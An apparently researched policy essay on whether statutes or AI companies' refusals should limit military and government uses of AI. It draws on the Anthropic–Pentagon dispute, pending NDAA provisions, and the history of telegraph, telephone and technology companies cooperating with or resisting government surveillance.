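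*Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. Rozenshtein asks readers who sided with Anthropic to imagine xAI refusing, under a different administration in 2029, to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of them would want the government to be able to drop xAI. He wants Congress to specify which systems the military may buy and what companies must or must not build into them.

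Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier reach a similar conclusion by looking at the AI market. Writing on Schneier on Security, they argue that leading models have become nearly interchangeable. Users prefer the best model from one company to the second-best, or even the tenth-best, only about six times in ten. Because the Pentagon can switch suppliers, a company's refusal mostly affects whose model it uses, while a law applies whichever model it picks. They therefore want new legal restrictions on any military uses the public finds unacceptable, and stronger protection for suppliers against government pressure.

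Gantt's complaint about unelected power is strongest when a company's refusal can bind the government. When it can't, Sanders and Schneier's point about alternatives has the most force. Legislation looks better than private limits in both cases, if legislatures pass it and governments obey it.

### How public rules could catch an abuse

Suppose a security agency buys phone location records from data brokers. It then asks a model to list everyone who attended anti-government protests, with their home addresses and closest associates. Agencies can often buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes several rules that would catch this abuse at different stages.

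The earliest limit is a statutory ban. Closing the "data broker loophole" could mean requiring a court order before an agency buys or searches data brokers' records. A ban would also immediately change what every contract for "any lawful use" permits, without any supplier having to negotiate, because searches without a court order would no longer be lawful.

Officials might break the ban in secret, so Forethought would also require agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. The request for the protesters' names would then leave evidence that officials could not lawfully destroy. Suppliers often cannot keep this evidence themselves because their government contracts forbid them to retain any data.

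Someone outside the agency still has to look at the logs. Forethought suggests using automated systems to alert a surveillance court or a congressional committee to suspicious requests, such as a request to sort citizens by political activity. It also suggests giving the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity in national security. GAO's auditors could compare the logs with the agency's purchases and ask why it had bought location data that no logged request used. With stronger whistleblower protections, an analyst who knew the answer could tell Congress.

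Congress and the courts would need capable AI and technical staff of their own, since no committee can read millions of log entries by hand. Forethought proposes training, custom tools, technical fellowships and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. Without these, Congress and the courts might have to rely on an agency's own summary of what its AI had done.

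Training legal limits into the model could stop the search before it produces the list. A proposal called law-following AI would have developers train government systems to obey the law even when an official instructs them otherwise. Forethought admits that nobody has settled which laws this should cover or how a model should assess whether an action is likely to be illegal. The request alone may not show whether a court has approved it. Such training also faces a legal obstacle, because the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's training of Claude to decline tasks as a form of manipulation. A statute requiring the training would give suppliers a much better defence. It would have to bind agencies too, because an agency running an open-weight model can retrain it to carry out requests it would otherwise refuse.

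Military force needs different safeguards. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise an autonomous weapon, restricting where it can operate, and capping the force that one person can command. A commander who wanted to send armed drones against protesters would then need colleagues' approval and drones that could operate inside the country.

Publicly owned computing is a more ambiguous remedy, because it would free a government from suppliers' refusals as well as their commercial conditions. The administration's 2027 defence request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Controlling its own computers would make the Pentagon less dependent on companies but no more answerable to the public. For a government-led AI project, Forethought wants mandatory outside audits, expiry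 dates and a governing board drawn from several groups. Computing capacity owned by Congress or the courts would be a better check, because they could test an agency's claims without using its computers.

### What is law and what is pending

Few of these rules exist. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that leaves critical questions unanswered, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Pentagon can rescind the directive at any time. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever its contracts allow, but they predate AI surveillance. The AI provisions in the spending package that Congress passed in February mostly call for reports, briefings and guidance, judging by the summary in Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026).

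The best chance of binding limits is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes six Senate bills on military AI and finds traces of most or all of the major ones in the Senate committee's version of the NDAA. The House version does less:

| Provision | What it would do |
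|---|---|
| Senate bans | Forbid AI to launch nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment |
| Senate section 1647 | Require that commanders can supervise and stop AI weapons and targeting systems; require realistic testing and a record of failures |
| Senate section 1653 | Require regulations that keep an accountable human chain of command over the use of force |
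| House section 1502 | Create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| House section 1524 | Make the Pentagon update its weapons directive and cover AI that materially influences decisions about force |

Two of the three Senate bans roughly match Anthropic's red lines. They follow a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, but the committee's version doesn't include her provision letting the defence secretary waive the autonomous weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances".

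The bans still leave large gaps. They cover only military AI, so they would not stop the FBI or an immigration agency from making the list of protesters. Just Security also objects that none of the proposed legislation addresses the speed of AI-assisted operations. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one at a time would have had about 86 seconds for each. At that speed, a person could approve every strike, as the law required, without having time to judge any of them.

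None of this was law at the start of December. The House passed its version narrowly in July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the overall level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the House had also arranged to attach its bill to a voter identification measure that was stuck in the Senate.

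Committee staff started merging the two versions in September anyway. By 2 December the talks were in their final stage, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. After the November elections, an analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* called the bill's passage "a coin toss".

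Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) does not list AI among the major unresolved disputes. That could help the AI provisions survive, or let negotiators drop them without attracting much attention. Meanwhile, disputes over a war, a budget and voter identification have delayed limits on AI for months, even though those limits have considerable support in the Senate.

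### Does a private refusal displace legislation?

Gantt concedes that the standoff between Anthropic and the Pentagon attracted public attention. His displacement argument is therefore about limits that a government accepts. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two prohibitions for much of 2025, and Congress set no comparable limits in that time. This fits his argument, but Congress had not set any before the prohibitions either.

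Legislators became much more active after the Pentagon rejected the limits. Forethought credits the dispute with bringing autonomous weapons and surveillance to Congress's attention, and the Senate bans resemble the red lines, which supports this. But the dispute was not the only cause. In the same months, the press reported that US forces had used AI in the Venezuela raid and to choose targets in Iran, which would have worried some senators anyway.

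On this evidence, an open refusal is more likely to help legislation than to displace it, but a limit that both sides quietly accept might displace it, as Gantt fears. The sensible response is to require the Pentagon to disclose which uses its suppliers have ruled out, so that voters can ask why Congress has not ruled them out too.

### The Church Committee as a precedent

Gantt cites the Church Committee as evidence that public exposure produces lasting law. In 1975 and 1976, this Senate inquiry exposed decades of domestic surveillance by intelligence agencies. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which required the government to get orders from a special court for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. Gantt adds that Congress amended the law in 2008 after the discovery of more surveillance by the National Security Agency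 (NSA).

Exposure of government surveillance has led to new laws more than once, though not always to stricter ones. In 2005 the press revealed that the NSA had been bypassing the FISA court since 2001, and Congress amended FISA in 2008. The amendment required court orders for targeting Americans abroad, but it is a poor example of protection because it also legalized much of the warrantless collection, provided the targets were foreigners overseas. After Snowden's 2013 disclosures, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

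These examples are also all successes, since exposures that led nowhere produced no statute to cite. The Church Committee worked just after Watergate, in a Congress controlled by the president's opponents. Similar conditions may return when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but reformers cannot count on such conditions.

None of these cases tests the displacement argument, because the companies involved mostly cooperated in secret rather than refused. An open objection from one of them might have led to exposure, and perhaps a law, much sooner.

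Congress took two or three years to act after each exposure. The secrecy before exposure usually lasted longer: about thirty years for the telegraph programme, four for the bypassing of the FISA court and about twelve for the phone records. This history therefore supports logs and outside audits, which could shorten the secrecy, more than it supports waiting for a scandal.

### Before a law exists, and after someone breaks it

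Until Congress acts, people have to rely on older statutes, a revocable directive and suppliers' refusals. Gantt thinks the illusion of protection is more dangerous than its visible absence. That is a gamble, and the people the government watches in the meantime would be harmed if it failed. Castro (2026) takes a more defensible position in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. He also wants the limits in statute, but he compares suppliers' safeguards to the layers of protection in other high-risk industries, where one check can catch what another misses. A company could answer much of Gantt's objection by promising that its red line will lapse once Congress legislates on the use it covers.

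O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive should need congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congressional inaction, which now leaves the executive free to proceed, would then block deployment. The rule might also delay useful systems, because Congress struggles to pass its annual defence bill.

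An executive that ignores the statute is a harder problem, as the NSA showed when it bypassed the FISA court. The people affected may never find out, so automatic reports to a court or committee would help. But if officials who were willing to break the ban also switched off the logging, the remaining obstacles would be the staff and AI systems told to carry out the search, and the companies that supply the systems.

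A supplier in that situation would be in a stronger position than Anthropic was in 2026. A contract for "any lawful use" would not cover the search, and the company would be upholding a rule made by Congress rather than its own. But it would still have to find out about the use and withstand retaliation from the government. Duffy wants Congress to clarify that the government cannot use laws aimed at foreign adversaries to retaliate against American companies. Without such protection, a supplier could lose its business for objecting, even if it was right about the law.

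## How telegraph and telephone companies answered surveillance requests

Whether powerful companies are a useful check on government depends partly on how often they refuse its requests. The longest record comes from telecommunications, where a few companies carried most of a country's international messages. Each company carried different telegrams, so each could deny the government messages it could not easily get elsewhere.

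### Operation SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, US military censors could lawfully read international telegrams. In August 1945 the Army wanted to keep receiving the foreign traffic, so it sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for it. The Senate's Church Committee reconstructed these events thirty years later, partly from Army memoranda.

An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused" the Army's request. A vice president of Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. The Army's representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president agreed the same day, at most three days after the refusal, provided that the attorney general did not find the programme illegal. RCA's president was willing to help on similar terms.

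The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 prohibited anyone who transmitted a message from divulging its contents, and the government had no warrants. The executives were apparently willing to ignore the lawyers' advice if the attorney general would protect them. The committee found no proof that he promised to, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

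The programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, ran until May 1975. RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave the government almost all their international messages, while Western Union's international business supplied only certain foreign traffic and stopped in 1972. The NSA, which took over the programme in 1952, estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years.

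The government also changed what it did with the telegrams. At first people sorted paper tapes by hand to find foreign messages. In the 1960s RCA and ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape, which the NSA could search by computer for the names of Americans on its "watch list", including antiwar protesters. The NSA never told the companies about these searches, and the companies never asked. Once they had handed over all the telegrams, they had no way to hold the government to the purpose they had agreed to.

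### Assurances instead of a law

In 1947 the companies demanded assurances from the defence secretary, the attorney general and the president. Defence Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that they would face no criminal liability or public exposure while the Truman administration lasted, but that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 his office asked Congress to relax section 605. A Senate committee approved the change in a closed session, but the vote was not unanimous. The Pentagon did not want a floor debate, so the bill went no further. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949. The committee that later investigated found no assurances after that, although the programme continued for another 26 years.

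The companies therefore had enough leverage to make a cabinet secretary seek a change in the law, but they used it to protect themselves rather than their customers. At a Church Committee (1975) hearing, Senator Gary Hart said that a company could also have threatened to leave SHAMROCK unless the government granted it some benefit or dropped an investigation. He added that the inquiry had found no sign of this.

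Western Union's withdrawal suggests that a company could stop cooperating without being punished. In 1972 company officials discovered that the NSA was still copying all messages to one foreign country, and they ended the arrangement. The committee reported no retaliation. By then the company was supplying much less than its competitors, so the government may not have thought the decision worth contesting.

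### Cooperation after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications without court orders. The *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 working draft by the agency's Inspector General that became public in 2013, describes how the NSA asked companies to help. Participation was voluntary. Three companies, which the draft calls A, B and C, could give the NSA access to 39%, 28% and 14% of calls into and out of the United States, or 81% in total. If these were market shares, the three companies alone would bring the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to at least 2,501 (39² + 28² + 14²), above the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market.

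All three companies agreed within days. Companies A and B had already contacted the NSA after the attacks to ask how they could help. Yet both had considerable leverage. Without Company A, the NSA's access would have fallen from 81% of international calls to 42%. General Keith Alexander, who became the agency's director in 2005, thought that losing A and B would permanently damage US signals intelligence.

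*Cooperation or Resistance?*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites leaked NSA documents that describe AT&T as a "highly collaborative" partner from the first days of the agency's surveillance programme. These documents are good evidence that AT&T cooperated. An AT&T engineer also revealed a room in a company building that appeared to be copying internet traffic for the agency, and the claim that AT&T copied "the whole Internet" rests on the engineer's account. AT&T said publicly that it helped the government only "in strict accordance with the law", as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *NSA keeping vast database of Americans’ phone calls*.

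Western Union also returned to "informal cooperation rather than legal compulsion", in the words of the Harvard chapter. By 2001 it mainly transferred money, so its business was very different from when it took part in SHAMROCK. But the scandal of the 1970s had not left a lasting rule against such arrangements, even at a company whose name was associated with it.

Other companies were less willing. According to the NSA Inspector General, the agency also approached four companies besides A, B and C:

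| Company | What the NSA got | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| D, an internet provider | Minimal support, ending in 2003 | None |
| E | Nothing lasting; its chief executive agreed to supply call records for security at the 2002 Winter Olympics, but its general counsel eventually decided against it | None |
| F, an internet provider | Nothing, although its chief executive had reportedly agreed | Fear of liability |
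| G | Nothing; the NSA dropped the request when the company wanted an outside lawyer's opinion | The NSA thought telling more people was too risky |

Three of the seven companies supplied substantial help, and the three with the most international calls agreed fastest. The NSA had worked with those three before 2001, so their existing relationships may explain their speed better than their size does. But these cases don't support the idea that a dominant company is more likely to refuse.

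Some companies that cooperated still asked for better legal cover. In 2003 Company C asked the attorney general for a written opinion and an order to comply, and he replied in a letter that the request was lawful and directed the company to comply. After the New York Times exposed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, one provider said it would rather supply phone records under a court order, and the surveillance court issued one in May 2006. The NSA's collection never paused, but the order limited how many people could see the records and required more reporting to the Justice Department. It did not settle whether the collection was legal, and an appeals court ruled against the collection in 2015.

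### Qwest's reported refusal

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a telephone company with 15 million customers. Much of the public account comes from anonymous sources and the lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive. According to the Associated Press (2006), the lawyer said that in autumn 2001 the government asked for customers' phone records without a warrant or approval from the surveillance court. Nacchio refused because he concluded that complying would violate the privacy requirements of the Telecommunications Act.

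USA Today's sources added that Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take its proposal to the surveillance court. The agency answered that the court "might not agree with them", one source recalled in a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The sources said the agency also rejected a request for a letter from the attorney general. If they are right, Qwest was open to helping but wanted someone outside the agency to confirm that the request was legal. Nacchio's successor, Richard Notebaert, ended the talks in late 2004, according to the USA Today account cited in Talking Biz News' *Qwest misses opportunity for good biz press* (2006).

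Qwest's refusal gave its customers some protection by denying the NSA direct access to its records, but it did not stop the programme. Companies A and B were still supplying records from their long-distance and international networks, which could include calls from Qwest customers that crossed those networks. The gap was therefore probably smaller than the number of Qwest's customers suggests, though nobody has published an estimate of how much the refusal damaged the programme.

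Nacchio also claimed that the government had punished Qwest, though for an earlier refusal. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he said the NSA had made an improper request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, and Qwest had then lost work it expected to win. Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* valued the lost contract at $200 million, while CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* described a $100 million project. The agency named other companies for a contract in July 2001, so Qwest cannot have lost that contract for refusing a request made that autumn.

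Nacchio had a strong reason to make this claim, because a jury had convicted him of 19 counts of insider trading and he said he had sold his shares while expecting secret government contracts to lift Qwest's revenue. The judge considered the retaliation argument irrelevant to the charges and did not let him present it to the jury. According to a press report quoted in emptywheel's *Update on the government's response to Nacchio* (2007), prosecutors produced a document showing that Qwest was one of more than a dozen vendors to the consortium that won the July contract. But emptywheel pointed out that the filing dated from February, before Nacchio made the claims it was supposed to refute. Being one of many vendors also does not show that Qwest got as much work as it would have without the refusal. The claim remains unproven because the published papers leave out what the NSA requested.

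USA Today's sources, as quoted in Sister Toldjah's *The latest non-scandal scandal news involving the NSA*, made a more modest allegation about the later talks. They said the NSA had suggested that Qwest's delays might affect its chances of future classified work. Even a hint like this could influence a company that already had such contracts and hoped for more.

### The 2008 immunity

In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a class action against AT&T, and other lawsuits followed. These cases could have established whether a phone company may rely on the president's word when a statute protects its customers, but Congress stopped most of them before the courts settled that question. The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 required courts to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general properly certified that the company had acted on a written request that described the programme as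 lawful and authorised by the president. The court did not have to decide whether the programme was lawful.

The NSA had been sending such letters from the start. According to its Inspector General, the agency sent 147 requests for assistance between October 2001 and December 2006. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that statute prohibited one part of the programme, the bulk collection of internet metadata. The next letters cited the approval of the White House counsel instead of the attorney general's, but Companies A, B and C kept supplying phone calls.

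Immunity for past cooperation also changes what a company can expect next time. Suppose a company's 15 million customers could win $1,000 each, or $15 billion in total, and its executives see a 1% chance of this. The expected cost of cooperating is $150 million, more than the profit from a government contract that would earn the company $100 million. If the executives think Congress would grant immunity nine times out of ten, the expected cost falls to $15 million, and the contract looks worthwhile. A company that refused gains nothing from the immunity and may still lose the contract.

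Supporters of immunity could answer that companies acted in good faith after a terrorist attack, and that lawsuits would discourage them from helping in the next emergency. Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, had argued similarly against exposing the SHAMROCK companies. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999), the committee's investigator, recalls that he shared this concern and recommended not naming the companies. The committee named them anyway, and they soon faced lawsuits. But Snider later saw intelligence agencies and companies continue to work together, with more lawyers and written agreements. His experience suggests that the threat of liability can make cooperation more careful without ending it.

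Immunity from lawsuits does not protect a company's reputation. After the Snowden disclosures, US technology companies lost foreign customers, which gave them a commercial reason to resist government demands.

### Why they cooperated, and what applies to AI

These cases show that a company with the market position to refuse a surveillance request may still choose to comply. They come from one country, mostly after a world war or a terrorist attack, and some refusals may never have become public. Even so, they seriously weaken the argument that leverage alone will lead companies to resist. How far this applies to AI suppliers depends on why the telecommunications companies cooperated.

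Secrecy probably mattered a great deal, because customers could not leave over something they knew nothing about and most employees had no chance to object. In 1946 the Army noted that only two or three people in each company knew about SHAMROCK. The executives particularly feared that the telegraph workers' union would expose it. The same problem would arise with AI used on classified networks, where even the supplier may not see what the government does. A dispute over contract terms is easier to make public, as Anthropic showed in 2026.

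Company witnesses said they had helped out of patriotism. They had an obvious reason to say so, but Companies A and B did volunteer before the NSA asked, and both the NSA and the telegraph companies denied any payment or favour. Even so, the executives kept asking for protection from the legal risk. Patriotism may also move AI executives in a war, especially if they already describe their work as a contribution to national defence.

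Telegraph and telephone companies also depended on federal regulators, and the Bell System had the Pentagon's support when it settled an antitrust case in 1956. It is plausible that this dependence led companies to comply with surveillance requests, but it is unproven, because the SHAMROCK record contains no threat to a licence. AI developers need no comparable licence to operate, but they do need permits for data centres and sometimes approval for exports, which would give a government similar though weaker ways to pressure them.

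Government contracts are a more direct concern for AI suppliers. The evidence that the NSA used contracts against Qwest is disputed, but the Pentagon openly used them against Anthropic and also threatened its business with other customers. AI companies therefore know that refusing the government could lose them business.

Legal liability gave some companies a reason to refuse surveillance requests. Qwest's lawyers could point to a statute that protected its customers' records, and Company F stayed out of the NSA's programme because it feared lawsuits. An AI company asked to hand over its users' conversations would be in a similar position. But a company that sells the government a model to analyse data the government already holds may not be breaching any duty to its own customers. It would then need immunity less, and its lawyers would have less reason to tell it to refuse.

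## How technology companies have resisted government demands

Unlike the telegraph companies, several technology companies have fought government demands in public. They have gone to court, redesigned products so that the companies themselves cannot read customers' data, and stopped selling some tools to the police. Their record includes the best evidence that powerful companies can restrain a state, though most of that evidence concerns data a company holds rather than a capability it sells.

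### Rozenshtein's surveillance intermediaries

The most influential account of this resistance is Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries*, named after the large companies that stand between the government and people's data. Like the anti-monopolists, many scholars had worried that a few large companies would be easier for a government to control, and AT&T's cooperation with government surveillance after 2001 seemed to prove them right. Rozenshtein replies that the government's dependence on a few companies also gives them power over it. Losing customers after the Snowden disclosures gave the companies a reason to use that power, and some of their leaders also oppose surveillance on principle.

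Rozenshtein describes three techniques. Companies insist on procedure by rejecting informal requests, handing over only the legal minimum and suing when they think a demand goes too far. They design products that are harder to search. He calls this "technological unilateralism", because a company can do it without asking a court or a legislature. They also mobilise public opinion and lobby for new laws.

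In December 2013, eight companies, including Google, Apple and Facebook, published a joint letter calling for an end to bulk data collection. The Nation's *The Internet Giants Oppose Surveillance—but Only When the Government Does it* pointed out that the letter ignored the companies' own collection of personal data, even though the NSA was using advertisers' tracking cookies to find its targets. The companies also had money at stake, since one analyst thought the Snowden leaks could cost them up to $180 billion by 2016. Resistance with a commercial motive can still protect people, but it may end when customers lose interest.

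Rozenshtein argues that much of the benefit of company resistance comes from bringing in other parts of government. A company that demands a court order puts the request before a judge, and one that complains publicly gives Congress information it might not otherwise get. Departments responsible for trade or foreign relations may then object to what an intelligence agency is doing. In his account, companies strengthen the ordinary checks on the executive rather than replacing them.

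Rozenshtein concludes that companies improve self-government when they inform the public and involve the courts, but damage it when they design products that prevent searches the law allows. Strong encryption blocks justified and abusive warrants alike. He was working at the Justice Department when he posted the article in 2017, according to *Alan Z. Rozenshtein on Digital Communications and Data Storage Companies* (Kenneth Anderson, 2017). The department had fought Apple over a locked phone a year earlier.

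### Why the same company cooperates and resists

Rozenshtein expected conflict between companies and the government to become normal. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Cooperation or Resistance?* describes a less stable relationship, in which the same company cooperates or resists as its incentives change. In the first half of 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each supplied at least some data for about 80% of the requests they received from US law enforcement. The law compelled most of these disclosures, so they do not show that the companies were eager to help. Search warrants and subpoenas, for example, made up about 83% of Facebook's 32,716 requests. The 80% figure also does not measure how much data the companies supplied for each request.

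The chapter traces several well-known refusals to business incentives. Google resisted a US subpoena in 2006 just as human rights groups were attacking it for launching a censored search engine in China. Microsoft fought over emails stored in Ireland partly because its cloud kept data near each customer, so it could easily obey a rule based on location. The same rule would have caused trouble for Facebook and Google, whose data moved around the world. Apple makes its money from devices, so it could advertise strong encryption without giving up a business built on reading users' data.

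Large customers also have more influence than individuals. People complained for 13 years about Google scanning Gmail messages to target advertisements, and Google agreed to stop only in 2017, when it was trying to win corporate customers. A company may therefore be less willing to resist a government that is one of its large customers.

*US Technology Companies and State Surveillance in the Post-Snowden Context* (Tréguer, 2018) lists seven factors that shape a company's response to government demands, including its dependence on public contracts, its internal culture, its managers' ties to the governing elite and the threat of criminal penalties. Tréguer finds that open resistance faded in the United States and France after 2015, as terrorism displaced surveillance in public debate. Apple's fight with the FBI in 2016 does not fit this pattern well, but the companies did cooperate more on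 removing terrorist content.

The famous refusals are also an unrepresentative sample, because companies publicise the stands that make them look good, secrecy rules hide other disputes, and quiet compliance rarely makes the news. *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries* draws on 47 interviews with company staff, investigators and prosecutors about ordinary search warrants. The staff mainly wanted to process warrants quickly. Investigators often described the data they wanted in outdated or imprecise terms, so staff had to interpret the requests and sometimes handed over more or less than the warrant called for. Google and Meta alone received over 230,000 legal demands in the United States in 2022. A few court battles over twenty years therefore reveal little about how often companies resist, though they show what can happen when one does.

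### Demands for data that a company holds

In a 2006 case, the Justice Department sought Google's search records to help defend a law restricting online pornography. Google objected that the subpoena was too broad and could expose trade secrets and users' identities. A judge ordered Google to supply a sample of 50,000 web addresses but denied the request for users' search queries. Google had protected its most sensitive records, but the government already had data from Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL, which had complied with similar subpoenas.

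Yahoo resisted a much more secretive demand under the Protect America Act of 2007, which let the government order companies to help it monitor people it believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo challenged its orders in the secret surveillance court and lost in 2008. It complied after the government asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day if it continued to refuse, and then lost its appeal. The appeals court published a censored opinion in 2009, but the public did not learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013. Until then, Yahoo could not warn its customers or rally support. The government got the data, so it did not need a substitute.

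Microsoft had more success at first. In 2013 it refused to obey a US warrant for emails on a server in Ireland, arguing that the warrant had no force abroad. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court. Before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Act requires US providers to produce data they control wherever they store it, though they can object in some cases where disclosure would break a foreign law. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

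Microsoft's refusal led to legislation that gave the government the power the company had denied it. Microsoft had supported the Act, which also gave companies clearer rules for conflicts between countries' laws. The outcome was fairly good for democratic control, since Congress settled the question openly, but it is less encouraging for people who expect a company's refusal to keep data from the government.

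### Apple and encryption

Apple has gone further than most companies in giving up access to its customers' data. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used. A judge ordered Apple to help disable some of the phone's security features. Apple did not deny that it could do this, but argued that the government lacked the legal authority and that the order would make its users less secure. Apple had obeyed similar orders at least 70 times, according to the Harvard chapter.

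In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, a judge agreed with Apple that the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue supporting orders, did not give the government this power. But the San Bernardino dispute ended without a ruling on Apple's objections, because the FBI found an outside party that could unlock the phone. Rozenshtein calls this a victory for Apple, which avoided writing the software but did not stop the search. Apple's refusal may have protected other users more than the owner of that phone, since the FBI had to find a flaw in one model instead of getting a method from Apple that it could request again.

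In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new UK customers after receiving a "technical capability notice" from the government. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue these notices, which can require a company to maintain a way for the authorities to get data. Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's online backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups even if served with a warrant.

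IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that without Advanced Data Protection, Apple keeps the keys to UK customers' backups, photos and notes, and can hand over the contents in response to a valid legal request. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. Apple can still say that it has never built a back door, but the UK authorities may have obtained much of the access they wanted to UK customers' data.

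Customers outside the UK fared better, largely because the US government intervened. The first notice had reportedly covered them too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times later reported that the UK had issued another order in September, and IBTimes UK reported that the revised demand covered only British users. According to the tribunal judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), two senior British government figures said Washington was no longer pressing the UK to withdraw the order.

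That judgment, on 19 November 2026, confirmed that the government had served a notice on Apple. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about an order the Home Office would not officially confirm. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple's first claim ended when circumstances changed, and it brought a second in July 2026. At a full hearing, expected in the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the power covers interception outside the UK and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The ruling does not require the government to withdraw the notice, as TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*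 notes.

Martin reports that the government responded that elected governments and independent judges should make decisions about public safety, rather than leaving them to "the boardrooms of technology companies". This is Palmer Luckey's argument about authority, and it has some force against a company that stores data in a form that no warrant can get. But the government had refused for nearly two years to confirm that the order existed, which made it hard for voters to judge its decision.

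### Refusing to sell a capability

More recent cases are closer to AI supply because the companies withheld a service. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to US police and would not do so until a national law regulated it.

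No law required the large technology companies to sell facial recognition to police, so they could refuse without going to court. But police could turn to specialists such as Clearview AI, which had copied three billion images of faces from the internet, according to The Contrarian's *The New Surveillance State*. The large companies stopped contributing to a practice they found troubling, but it continued, and Congress did not pass the law that Microsoft wanted.

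In August 2025 the Guardian and its reporting partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Employees and activists were already protesting Microsoft's work with the Israeli military. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It said its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians.

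Because Microsoft would not look at the customer's content, it relied on its own business records and might not have acted without the journalists' reporting. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft showed that a supplier can withdraw from a powerful military customer, but there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped.

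### The cases compared

The table sets these cases beside the telegraph and telephone companies' responses to surveillance requests.

| Case | Market position | Secret at the time? | Was refusal lawful? | Did the practice stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies, 1945–75 | Three companies with different international traffic | Yes | Yes, and cooperation was probably illegal | Only in 1975, after they had cooperated for 30 years |
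| AT&T, from 2001 | One of the largest carriers | Yes | Yes, because participation was voluntary | No, AT&T cooperated |
| Qwest, 2001–04 | Regional telephone company | Yes | Apparently, since it received no court order | No, other companies supplied records |
| Google, 2006 | Leading search engine with large rivals | No | Partly | Partly, since Google kept its search queries |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Major email provider | Yes | No, the courts ruled against it | No |
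| Microsoft's Irish server, 2013–18 | One of several large email providers | No | Yes, under the 2016 appeals ruling | Only until the CLOUD Act |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Sole controller of iPhone software | No | Unsettled | No, the FBI found another way into the phone |
| Apple in the UK, from 2025 | Sole controller of its backup service | Officially, until November 2026 | Undecided | No, but the demand reportedly narrowed to UK users |
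| Facial recognition, 2020 | Large companies competing with specialists | No | Yes | No, police had other suppliers |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | One of three leading cloud companies | Until journalists exposed it | Yes | Microsoft's part stopped; the rest is unknown |

### What gave the refusals their effect

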